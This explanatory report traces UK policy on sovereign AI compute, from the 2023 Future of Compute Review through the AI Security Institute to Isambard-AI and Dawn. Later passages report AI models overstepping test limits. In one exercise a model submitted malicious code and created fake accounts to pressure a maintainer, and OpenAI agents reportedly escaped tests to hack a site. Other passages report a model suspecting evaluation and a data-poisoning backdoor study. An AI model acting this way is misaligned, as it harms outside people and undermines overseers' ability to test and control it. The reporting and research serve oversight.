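# The UK's push for sovereign AI compute, from the Future of Compute Review to Isambard-AI

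## The Future of Compute Review and the shortage it found

Sovereign AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that the public sector owns, allocates to users, or both. British governments of both main parties have tried to secure it since 2023. The usual alternative is to rent from large cloud companies, most of them American. Renting works well for many businesses, but less well for a university group that cannot afford weeks on thousands of chips or a public body that must keep sensitive data under its own control. The advisers who started the British programme also had a political motive. A country that relies on foreign companies for computing power has little say over what those companies build with theirs, and the advisers hoped public investment would give Britain more.

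"Compute" here means processing power, memory, storage and networking assembled at scale for tasks beyond an everyday computer, as defined in the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). For AI, the most important part is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Developers use GPUs and similar chips, known as accelerators, to train and run AI models. Computing centres grant time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so 100 GPUs running for a day use 2,400 GPU-hours.

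An exascale machine can do at least a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second, or one exaflop. A petaflop is a thousandth of that. Exascale is measured using the high-precision arithmetic that physics simulations need. AI can work with much lower precision, which lets a machine do many more calculations a second. Italy's Leonardo supercomputer reaches 175 petaflops on the scientific measure and 10 exaflops on the AI one, which is 57 times higher, so an "AI exaflop" is much easier to reach than exascale.

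Boris Johnson's Conservative government launched the review in June 2022. Rishi Sunak, who had announced it as chancellor, was prime minister when it came out in March 2023. Labour took office under Keir Starmer in July 2024. Andy Burnham, also Labour, succeeded Starmer on 20 July 2026, as the Associated Press's *The Latest* (2026) reported.

The UK government's *Independent Review of the Future of Compute* (2022) came out under Rishi Sunak, although a banner on its web page wrongly attributes it to the Johnson government. The page dates from June 2022, but officials added the report only on 6 March 2023, and its covering letter is addressed to Jeremy Hunt and Michelle Donelan, two of Sunak's ministers.

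### What the panel found

Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering and a vice president of research at Google, led a panel of five. According to the UK government's *Chancellor launches review of UK's advanced computing at London Tech Week*, the panel was to work out what compute the country would need over ten years, how to give researchers and industry internationally competitive access to it at reasonable cost, and what part it should play in making Britain a "science superpower".

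The Future of Compute Review found that Britain had 1.3% of the world's supercomputer performance in November 2022. No British machine ranked in the top 25 of the Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers. The best public system, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, came 28th, with about one fifty-sixth of the power of Frontier, the American machine at the top. In 2005 only the United States had been clearly ahead of Britain, but by 2022 Britain had fallen to tenth among countries.

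These rankings use the high-precision measure, so they are a poorer guide to AI capacity than the panel's count of GPUs. The panel counted 984 A100s, then the standard Nvidia chip for training large models, open to British researchers: 456 on Tursa, 320 at Cambridge and 208 on Baskerville in Birmingham. Another machine had 504 chips of the previous generation. Planned upgrades would add 346 A100s by 2025. Leonardo had about 14,000 A100s and Perlmutter, an American public machine, had about 6,000, though AI researchers shared both with other sciences. Two private companies also had more, with OpenAI using 10,000 GPUs in 2020 and Meta 21,400 A100s in 2022.

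The British chips were also in heavy use. Cambridge had fully allocated its machine six months ahead, and Baskerville averaged 82% use in 2022. That is close to the practical maximum, because queued jobs rarely fit every free slot.

FermiNet illustrates what the shortage meant for a research group. Scientists at Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind introduced this neural network in 2020 to approximate solutions to the Schrödinger equation for many interacting particles, which governs how electrons behave in molecules and solids. Baskerville's *Case Studies* explain that accurate solutions would make new materials and medicines cheaper to find, but are extremely hard to compute for all but the smallest systems, so chemists nearly always use approximations. The FermiNet work needed 850,000 GPU-hours, which the team got on JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer. It would have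 taken about 36 days on all 984 British A100s with every other user locked out, or 170 days on Baskerville alone.

The panel concluded that the research "would have been impossible to do in the UK". That overstates the case a little, because the 984 chips could have done the work in thirty-six days if they had not been on separate machines that were already busy. Britain did supply part of the computing for this line of work. Imperial College London's *quantum monte carlo meets machine learning* lists about 300,000 GPU-hours on Baskerville, and *Neural Wave Functions for Superfluids* (2023), a later paper using the same approach, acknowledges both Baskerville and the German centre. Imperial also gives the German grant as 10 million GPU-hours, almost twelve times the panel's figure, though the two may refer to different awards. If the larger number is right, the 984 chips would have needed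 about fourteen months, so Britain lacked the available capacity on either figure.

The panel also expected many of the European machines open to British scientists to close by 2027, and Britain had no right to use their successors. Commercial cloud services had been too expensive for the chemistry project, and the connections between their chips were too slow. Some groups could use company machines for free, but the panel thought this arrangement depended too much on goodwill to support long-term public research.

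### Ten recommendations, two of them for large machines

The first three recommendations concern organisation: a ten-year vision with a roadmap, a national body to coordinate scattered facilities, and help for new users, especially small firms. The next four cover an exascale machine, better access through the cloud, more capacity for AI research, and energy use and carbon emissions. The final recommendations cover skills, security and international partnerships. The panel warned ministers against adopting only some of them, since machines would achieve little without trained staff or coordination.

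The review proposed reaching exascale in two steps. The government would immediately buy at least 250 petaflops, more than ten times the power of ARCHER2, then add compatible hardware to reach a full exaflop by 2026, no more than two years after the first step. This would give developers a system to practise on, since many British scientific programs needed re-engineering or rebuilding before they could exploit an exascale machine full of accelerators. Time was short because suppliers quoted about 18 months from contract to working machine, and the managers of ARCHER2 expected to retire it in 2025. The review put the cost of Frontier at about $600 million. Hunt responded in his Spring Budget the same month with around £900 million for an exascale computer, according to Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*.

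The AI recommendation was smaller and more urgent. The panel wanted an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators by summer 2023, open to academic and commercial users and supported by datasets and skilled staff. That was only a few months after publication. The panel knew that nobody could procure and build a large system so fast, so it suggested renting commercial cloud capacity until one was ready. The machines that formed the resource, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, came later.

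### Where the figure of 3,000 came from

The panel gave three grounds for the number: what British academics already had, what competing countries were investing, and what a growing research community would need if it also wanted to train large models. It showed no calculation leading from these to 3,000, but it compared the number with two recent academic projects. Researchers had trained BLOOM, an open language model, on 384 A100s for four months using Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. GLM-130B, a Chinese model, was trained on 768 A100s for a little over two months.

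Training BLOOM took 384 GPUs four months, or 1,536 GPU-months, which 3,000 of the same GPUs would complete in about 16 days. *BLOOM* (2022) gives the total as 1,082,990 compute hours, which works out at 15 days. The Chinese model would take about as long. These estimates assume that the work spreads over eight times as many chips without losing efficiency. Some efficiency is always lost, but newer chips would have shortened the time.

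By the standard of university research, 3,000 GPUs was a generous number. At 80% use, they would supply about 21 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 25 projects the size the panel reported for the FermiNet grant. The machine could have occasionally trained a model the size of BLOOM and still had most of the year left for smaller experiments.

The target looks much less generous over time. The panel noted that the compute behind the most advanced models was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate, a model in BLOOM's relative position two years later would need sixteen times the compute, and training it would occupy the entire machine for more than eight months instead of 16 days. The panel said capacity should grow with demand but set no later target.

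The same report mentions a suggestion by Anthropic, the American AI developer, that the US public sector would need around 100,000 GPUs to compete with private laboratories. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2023) reproduces Anthropic's original submission, made in June 2022 about a planned American research resource. The submission put the cost at roughly $4 billion over three years and proposed reserving about 30% of the capacity for a few industry-scale projects. That reserve alone would have been ten times the size of the whole British resource.

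The United States has about five times Britain's population, so a proportionate British request would have been closer to 20,000 GPUs. Cost does not obviously explain why the panel asked for only 3,000. Anthropic's estimate implies about $40,000 per GPU over three years, so 3,000 would have cost about $120 million, much less than Hunt provided for exascale. Costs do not scale exactly with the number of GPUs, but the panel could have asked for several times as many without changing the total bill's order of magnitude.

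### Competitiveness and the "agency to steer"

The review makes two arguments for AI compute, which call for different amounts. One is that British science will become less competitive if researchers lack the GPUs to do good work, because they will leave for companies and countries that have them, and the discoveries and start-ups will go too. The panel admitted that its evidence for this was partly anecdotal, but the figures on machines running at capacity and on foreign grants support the argument.

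The panel's other argument was that, without adequate compute, Britain "lacks the agency to steer the development of frontier AI" in line with its own values and objectives. Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, which the panel said only a handful of large, mostly foreign companies could build. Tech Monitor noted at the time that some industry and academic leaders wanted a sovereign large language model, and the panel described one such plan, the Alan Turing Institute's proposed Turing Foundation Model.

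The 3,000 figure supports the first argument, because the panel derived it from the needs of academics and tested it against models that academics had trained. Meta had already used seven times as many A100s, and the panel never explained how a machine of this size would let Britain influence what Meta or OpenAI did. It might help indirectly, by giving people experience they could later use to advise the state or test its suppliers' models. That is a reasonable hope, but it is a case for building expertise, which does not require as many chips as the companies have.

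Some forms of scrutiny need hardly any compute. In the same submission, Anthropic cited an estimate by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, that a study of bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 cost less than $100 in computing. Such a study does need access to the model.

### The compute-governance objection

In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, five specialists in AI policy welcomed the proposed AI Research Resource but called the panel's report a missed opportunity because it did not address how government might oversee the use of compute. They thought such oversight would be a more direct way to steer AI. The five were Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank; Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk; Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of GovAI; and Girish Sastry of OpenAI.

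Their argument starts from a practical difference between compute and the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and talent are hard for a government to track. Advanced chips are easy to count and hard to copy, and they sit in relatively few places. Since the riskiest models also need the most chips, a government could watch the largest users and leave everyone else alone. The five made four proposals:

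- Users who want large amounts of time on the public resource would have to show that they will use it responsibly, or accept outside review.
- Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold, at first voluntarily, and might later need a licence.
- Cloud providers would check the identity of their very largest AI customers, as banks must.
- The public resource would give academics access to the leading companies' finished models as well as to raw compute.

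GovAI stressed the risks of compute-intensive AI in its evidence to the review and recommended structured access to models to guard against misuse.

The critics were right that none of the ten recommendations deals with risky uses of AI, but the body of the report addresses risk somewhat more than they suggested. In the paragraph on novel risks, the panel said that government might consider ethics and safety oversight of the research it supports. It also said that public investment could fund work on technical ways to monitor and verify the compute used to train and deploy advanced systems, possibly ones with both civilian and military uses. Elsewhere it proposed that public facilities host companies' models and give selected users controlled access to them, which comes close to the critics' fourth proposal. The panel made these suggestions in passing, without setting a deadline or naming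 a responsible body, and its brief had not asked about regulation.

The four proposals also differ in whom they could cover. Conditions on the use of a public machine bind only the people who apply to use it, and a company that owns 20,000 GPUs has no reason to apply for a share of 3,000. Reporting rules and customer checks could cover such a company, but they depend on legal authority over firms and data centres, many of them outside Britain. The government could pursue these two measures without buying any chips.

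## The case for state AI expertise and the safety institute

A government with its own GPUs also needs people who know how to use them, and in early 2023 most people who had built frontier models worked for private companies. Advisers proposed two ways for the state to gain expertise. It could back a British model or hire specialists to examine the models companies were already building.

### Plans for a British model

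In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a committee of outside experts called the AI Council urged ministers to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models. These models, which power chatbots, learn to write from huge amounts of text. Without sovereign capability, the government risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies", according to the council's *The UK Large Language Models Opportunity* (2022).

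The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed building a Turing Foundation Model. Developers train a foundation model on broad data so that it can serve many purposes. The AI Council listed what the institute's programme needed: a large compute resource, basic research on building language models, training programmes and a way to involve start-ups. Compute was an obstacle because training a model the size of BLOOM would have occupied nearly 40% of the A100 GPUs open to British researchers for four months.

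Business leaders and politicians made similar proposals. In February 2023 a BT executive told MPs that Britain urgently needed its own language model so that its companies could compete with American and Chinese rivals, according to Lewis Silkin's *Could UK build a national large language AI model* (2023). The same month Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, proposed that the government lead the development of a general-purpose AI in the first of a series of reports called *A New National Purpose*.

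In April 2023 the AI Council listed "access to cutting edge AI capabilities that are critical for maintaining national security" among its aims. A contract with a foreign company can provide that access, but the company may later withdraw it. Only a model under British control would remove that risk, but the country would have to keep paying for new versions to stay near the frontier.

### The Blair–Hague sequel and the Sentinel laboratory

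*A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, June 2023), Blair and Hague's second report, dealt only with AI. It described Britain as "overly dependent on a single US-owned and funded entity", Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Times Higher Education cited an analysis in which DeepMind accounted for the vast majority of the top AI papers by UK-based researchers in 2020. But Macon-Cooney and colleagues also credited DeepMind's headquarters with drawing exceptional talent to London, and they hoped the state could recruit that talent.

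They gave three reasons why the state needed its own experts. Competition gave companies an incentive to put other things ahead of safety, and companies that controlled advanced AI might become more powerful than governments. The third reason holds even if every company behaves well: "The government cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict." They also wanted advice from people without a commercial interest, but told ministers to prioritise input from leading technology companies because those companies had the expertise. They proposed a light code of conduct for industry experts on secondment to government.

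Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that the Turing Institute had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" and that its recent AI strategy made little or no mention of large language models. They argued that lack of money did not fully explain these failings, since EleutherAI, an open-source group, and Mila, a Canadian institute, had made good progress on fairly low budgets. They wanted the government to wind down the institute's AI work and give the money to a new national laboratory.

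Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing Institute's director, called the comments "ill-informed" and said that Blair's institute had not consulted widely. He told Times Higher Education that the Turing was "uniquely placed" to advise government because it could draw on experts across the country, and he asked for significant investment in AI research. The AI Council's memo offers some support for his view, since it shows that the Turing was working on foundation models by 2022. But the complaint was that few of the Turing's experts worked at the frontier, and having a wide network does not refute that. The Turing had also not yet built the model it had proposed.

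The new laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, would develop ways to test, interpret and control the most capable AI systems, keep the government's understanding close to the state of the art, and fund alternative kinds of AI that might be easier to control. Macon-Cooney and colleagues did not want it to compete with the companies. They wrote that it should study the most advanced systems but push capabilities further only if safety improved too. In time it would become the "brain" of an international regulator modelled loosely on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities.

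They set no budget for Sentinel, but for comparison they cited the roughly £1 billion a year that DeepMind spent before merging with Google's other AI team. They thought it better not to fund the laboratory at all than to fund it too poorly to matter internationally. Companies could volunteer their models' code and other details for inspection, or the law could require it. Governments in the scheme could also refuse to buy models above a certain capability until Sentinel had evaluated them. If enough governments joined, this purchasing rule would give a country without its own frontier AI company some bargaining power.

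In the same report, Macon-Cooney and colleagues called for 30,000 accelerators, ten times the review's target, and an exascale machine within a year. They objected that the review's 3,000 was only a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model. At Anthropic's estimate of about $40,000 per GPU, the larger resource would have cost about $1.2 billion over three years, slightly more than Hunt had provided for exascale. Training compute was doubling about every six months, so a tenfold increase would have matched about 20 months of growth and would not have kept Britain near the frontier for long. They did, however, ask for regular reviews of the resource's size.

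### From public services to safety tests

Sunak and Donelan had already announced £100 million for a new Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised to build "'sovereign' national capabilities" so that public services could benefit from the technology. The money was for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first pilots in public services due within six months. The taskforce would also help direct the much larger compute budget towards foundation models.

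The announcement of the £100 million AI taskforce referred to developing the "safe and reliable use" of foundation models, but did not commit the state to training one. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) nevertheless reported that the taskforce would develop such models. Macon-Cooney and colleagues pointed out that £100 million was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget.

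The emphasis changed within months. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair in June, Sunak spoke of British leadership in "AI safety and development", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce had a new name by 12 September, when Hogarth appeared before a Lords committee as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). It kept the same team and £100 million in funding. In November, after an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

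The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the institute's purpose as "carefully examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI". The institute's job was to find out what each new model could do and to inform future regulation, whereas public service procurement had been central in April. The document also adopted the argument for state expertise, stating that governments must "develop their own sophisticated technical and sociotechnical expertise". Ministers promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource.

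The aim therefore moved towards testing other people's models, though more from buying and using AI than from building it. A minister later conceded to peers that a lot of the government's message had been about safety because so much effort had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit. He wished the government could talk "with equal emphasis about safety and innovation", according to UK Parliament. The committee's chair remarked on the taskforce's "continual name changes" and asked whether the government still planned a sovereign language model.

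That idea survived outside the institute. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported that a Lords committee had recommended exploring an "in-house" British model. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford specialist in machine learning who had since joined the Lords, called the plan "pointless", according to The Stack's *House of Lords homegrown "sovereign" British LLM plan slammed as "pointless"*. Under Starmer, University College London led a smaller project, UK-LLM, which aimed to build a model that could reason in English and Welsh. *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* lists the American chip company Nvidia as one of the project's partners.

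The institute changed its name again on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, relaunched it as the AI Security Institute (AISI) at a conference in Munich. It would focus on serious risks "with security implications" and crime, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses that make them dangerous to use in defence. AISI's basic method was still to test models made elsewhere.

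### How far AISI is a sovereign capability

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, has described AISI as "scientific capability inside government", Computer Weekly reported. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, around a fifteenth of the DeepMind budget that Macon-Cooney and colleagues had used as a yardstick for Sentinel. The comparison is a little unfair, because AI companies spend much of their money on training models, which AISI does not need to do.

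The AI Security Institute's tests give the government information it could not easily get any other way. In December 2026 its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* described tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. A model may behave better when it suspects a test than in ordinary use, which makes good results weaker evidence of safety. The institute warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

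AISI also gets models in a form the public does not. In one exercise it asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, and AISI had left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

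The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) called the incident serious, although no real-world harm followed. The institute published its own analysis on the same day as Anthropic's and has since tightened its security. The episode gives mixed evidence about state expertise. AISI could investigate a model's behaviour in detail instead of leaving the explanation to the developer. But it had underestimated what the model might do with an open internet connection, a kind of risk that a government testing body exists to judge.

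Ministers can call on this expertise directly. In November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the state of AI safety. The institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

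Keeping such advisers independent is harder because government and the companies recruit from the same small group. Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research, advised ministers on setting up the original taskforce. By September 2026 he had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford's post was at ARIA, not AISI, but AISI tests Anthropic's models and needs people with similar experience.

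AISI is a sovereign capability in the sense that its staff work for the British state and can tell ministers things a company might prefer to keep quiet. But it does not give Britain a model to fall back on. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the country has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones.

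### Testing by consent

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Developers agreed at Bletchley Park to allow testing before release, but in 2024 MPs were worried by reports that the institute could not get some models, according to Computer Weekly. Cooperation seems to have improved since. In May 2026 a minister praised AISI as one of the few laboratories in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies, Westminster Brief reported.

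The arrangement is still voluntary. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* called AISI's work invaluable but stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs warned that companies might withhold a new model or fail to disclose an incident. Nothing obliged a company to act if AISI judged its model less safe than the company did. The MPs listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to restrict or halt their use.

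Labour had planned to fill some of these gaps. Soon after taking office, it promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. eWeek reported that an AI bill would make the institute an "arm's length government body", which would have given it more independence from ministers. The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and a statutory footing would not in itself have given it the power to compel them.

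The commitment then faded. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That approach works for a medical device or a lending decision, but it doesn't settle who may inspect a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to a particular use.

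Pressure for legal powers grew in 2026. In July several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called in September for an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems. As its title suggests, being able to switch off a foreign model would not give the UK a British one to replace it.

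The government's most concrete step was to table an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026. According to Smith, who opposed it, the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refused. It would apply to developers whose models had become critical to bodies such as energy companies and data centres. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

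Smith's main objection was that more regulation could deprive Britain of access to the models it depends on. She cited GovAI research that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. This is some evidence that regulation reduces access, but most models still arrived on time in both places. Enforcement is a harder problem. The Commons business committee noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of British law, so Britain's main sanction would be to restrict a product that its own businesses want.

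On 30 November 2026 Burnham also called on countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and he wants a G20 deal in 2027. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted the same month that Britain itself had no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI.

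## Isambard-AI, Dawn and the AI Research Resource

In November 2023, ministers promised the safety institute priority access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR). At the time, the resource consisted of a Cambridge machine not yet in regular service and a contract for another in Bristol. It did not fully open until July 2025.

The larger machine, Isambard-AI, belongs to the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with an H100 GPU. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the computer. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the cost of the hardware and its data centre at over £200 million. Electricity and staff bring the total to more than £300 million over five or six years. All three authors work at Bristol, where Simon McIntosh-Smith directs the supercomputing centre.

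Isambard-AI draws less than 5 megawatts. Each GPU can use over 600 watts, and the chips are packed too closely for fans to cool them efficiently, so pipes carry liquid to metal plates on the chips. Cooling adds only about 6% to the computer's own electricity use, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has less than a fifth as many chips as Isambard-AI. It has 256 Dell servers with four Intel GPUs each, 1,024 in all, and also uses liquid cooling (Alam, 2025). Early users had access to about 400 of its chips in July 2024. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that both machines had their full number of chips in July 2025 and that neither had grown by April 2026.

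Nvidia, HPE, Intel and Dell, which supplied the machines, are all American. Owning the machines lets British public bodies decide who uses them, and no supplier can withdraw them as a cloud company could withdraw a service. But replacing or expanding them means buying from the same few firms again.

### How Bristol built a supercomputer in a car park

In July 2023 the government asked supercomputing centres whether any could house a large AI machine within 12 months. The University of Bristol was already preparing a site for Isambard 3, a conventional supercomputer, in the car park of a research centre on the edge of the city. The site had spare room and up to 5 megawatts of power. The university proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs, the number in the Future of Compute Review.

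The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then asked for the largest system that could run on 5 megawatts. HPE won the contract in mid-October and, with Nvidia, fitted 5,448 chips within that power limit.

Bristol saved the most time on the building. It ordered a modular data centre, which arrives by lorry in factory-made sections. Planning permission on the science park took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. The first sections arrived on 11 March 2024 and took a day to assemble. Fifteen days later, engineers switched on the first 168 chips and repeated the tests the machine had passed at the factory.

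McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the full system, including the other 5,280 chips, to be in service by the end of 2024, but it was more than six months late. The University of Bristol says the project still took less than two years from concept to operation, when machines of this size usually take three to five. Britain got almost twice as many accelerators as the review had asked for, but two years later than the review had wanted.

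This method would be hard to repeat on a much larger scale because it depended on a site that already had enough electricity. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would need about 100 megawatts. In November 2026 the Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into British computing infrastructure, whose concerns include electricity costs and grid connections (Business Quarter, *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026).

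### Twenty-one AI exaflops and a fifth of an exaflop

Isambard-AI is well short of exascale by the scientific measure. Its headline figure of 21 AI exaflops is based on a different measure, so it can't be compared directly with the exascale threshold.

Much of the gap comes from precision. Scientific rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, while the 21-exaflop figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, in which a number can take at most 256 values.

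The two figures also come from different methods. The AI figure is a theoretical peak, based on 5,448 chips at about 4 petaflops each. That peak assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero, so most real work runs well below it. The scientific ranking uses a timed test. In June 2025 Isambard-AI ran it for 58 minutes on 1,260 of its four-chip groups and averaged 171.8 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop) per group, according to Lockwood's *Isambard AI*. The total is about 216 petaflops, or just over a fifth of an exaflop, and the AI figure is 97 times higher.

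Germany's JUPITER, which uses the same family of Nvidia chips, scored 1.000 exaflop in the same test, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). By that measure, it is between four and five times as powerful as Isambard-AI.

Isambard-AI entered the world ranking in 11th place. By November 2026 it was 15th and Dawn was 117th, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). These positions understate how much Isambard-AI helped British AI researchers. In less than a week, it could supply the GPU-hours that the FermiNet team had to find in Germany, and on faster chips.

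### Who gets time on the machines

The service is free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms, according to another minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. Free computer time for a company is a form of state aid, so subsidy rules also apply.

Applicants choose a route based on who they are and how much computing time they need. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, described three routes at the start of 2026. Rapid Access is always open to small and medium-sized organisations developing an AI product that is not yet on the market. It offers up to 20,000 GPU-hours over three months, equivalent to about nine GPUs running continuously. Gateway, for researchers, is also always open, while the Innovator route had a closing date. Larger allocations of computing time come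 through competitions known as calls.

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out how the government wanted to choose between projects. Part of the capacity is for general use, and part is for research on national priorities, including medicine, materials, nuclear fusion, engineering biology and quantum technology. AISI and the Sovereign AI unit, which passes computer time to start-ups, each have a guaranteed share and decide how to use it.

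The Roadmap criticised earlier systems for focusing on keeping machines full rather than on what the work achieved. It promised "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality", which means some projects will lose out. If Isambard-AI ran at 80% of capacity and shared a year's time evenly among 1,000 projects, each would get about 38,000 GPU-hours. That is plenty for many experiments, but far too little to train a large model.

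Projects use very different amounts of computing time. A team at Manchester adapted an Nvidia weather model to map British air pollution in two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. UK-LLM, the project to build language models for Welsh and other British languages, has used more than half a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. That is equivalent to running the whole machine for about four days.

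AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used Isambard-AI to study data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious text where an AI developer is likely to collect it for training. They found that about 250 documents could install a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes, although most researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. The experiment requires control over the training data, so researchers cannot run it on a company's finished model. The study is good evidence that public compute can build public expertise.

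Medical researchers also value the machine because it lets them keep patient data in the UK. A team at King's College London used data that never left the country to train a system to help pathologists diagnose cancer. An American cloud company's data centre in Britain could also have kept the data in the country, but the company would have controlled the hardware.

### What the first evaluation can show

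In February 2025 the government hired the consultancy London Economics for about £265,000 to evaluate the programme. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts, the evaluation would examine whether AIRR had led to more scientific output, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the baseline evaluation in November 2026. London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". It counted 414 projects at 43 universities, which were the heaviest users. In its survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services, as Salmon reported.

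The survey shows that the service works for people who get access, which was far from certain for a machine built in a hurry, and what those people believe they gained. It cannot show how much of that gain the machines caused, because nobody knows what the same teams would have done without them. Some would have rented cloud time or run a smaller study. Users of a free service also have a reason to praise it, and "new innovations, products or services" could cover anything from a research method to a drug on sale.

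When a call has more good applicants than it can give compute time to, evaluators could compare the projects that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. The two groups should be similar in quality, so later differences in papers, products or investment would be much better evidence of the compute's effect.

There should be enough unsuccessful applicants for this. The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI in its first year drew more demand than it could meet, and it counted about 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users. London Economics found that capacity had been sufficient during the period it studied, although it saw signs of strain as new allocations began. The two accounts may differ because they cover different months, or because a survey of users leaves out applicants who were turned away.

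A companion report gives a central estimate that public investment in British AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent. The estimate covers such investment in general and is not a measured return on Isambard-AI and Dawn. The full service had been open for only 16 months when the figure came out, and most of the benefits of research take years to appear, so any such figure must rest largely on forecasts. On Isambard-AI's lifetime cost of about £300 million, a sixfold return would mean £1.8 billion in benefits. Whether that is plausible depends mainly on how much of the research, and of any private investment that follows, would have happened anyway, which cannot be determined from the user survey.

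### Edinburgh's exascale machine, cancelled and revived

The Conservative plan also included an exascale computer, which was more expensive than Isambard-AI and would take longer to deliver. Hunt announced funding for it in March 2023, and that October the Sunak government chose Edinburgh to host it.

In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved the £800 million Edinburgh project, along with £500 million that the Conservatives had promised for more AIRR capacity. Isambard-AI and Dawn went ahead. Labour said the Conservatives had made these promises without setting aside the money, which the Conservatives disputed. Salmon describes the arguments over the Edinburgh money as "protracted".

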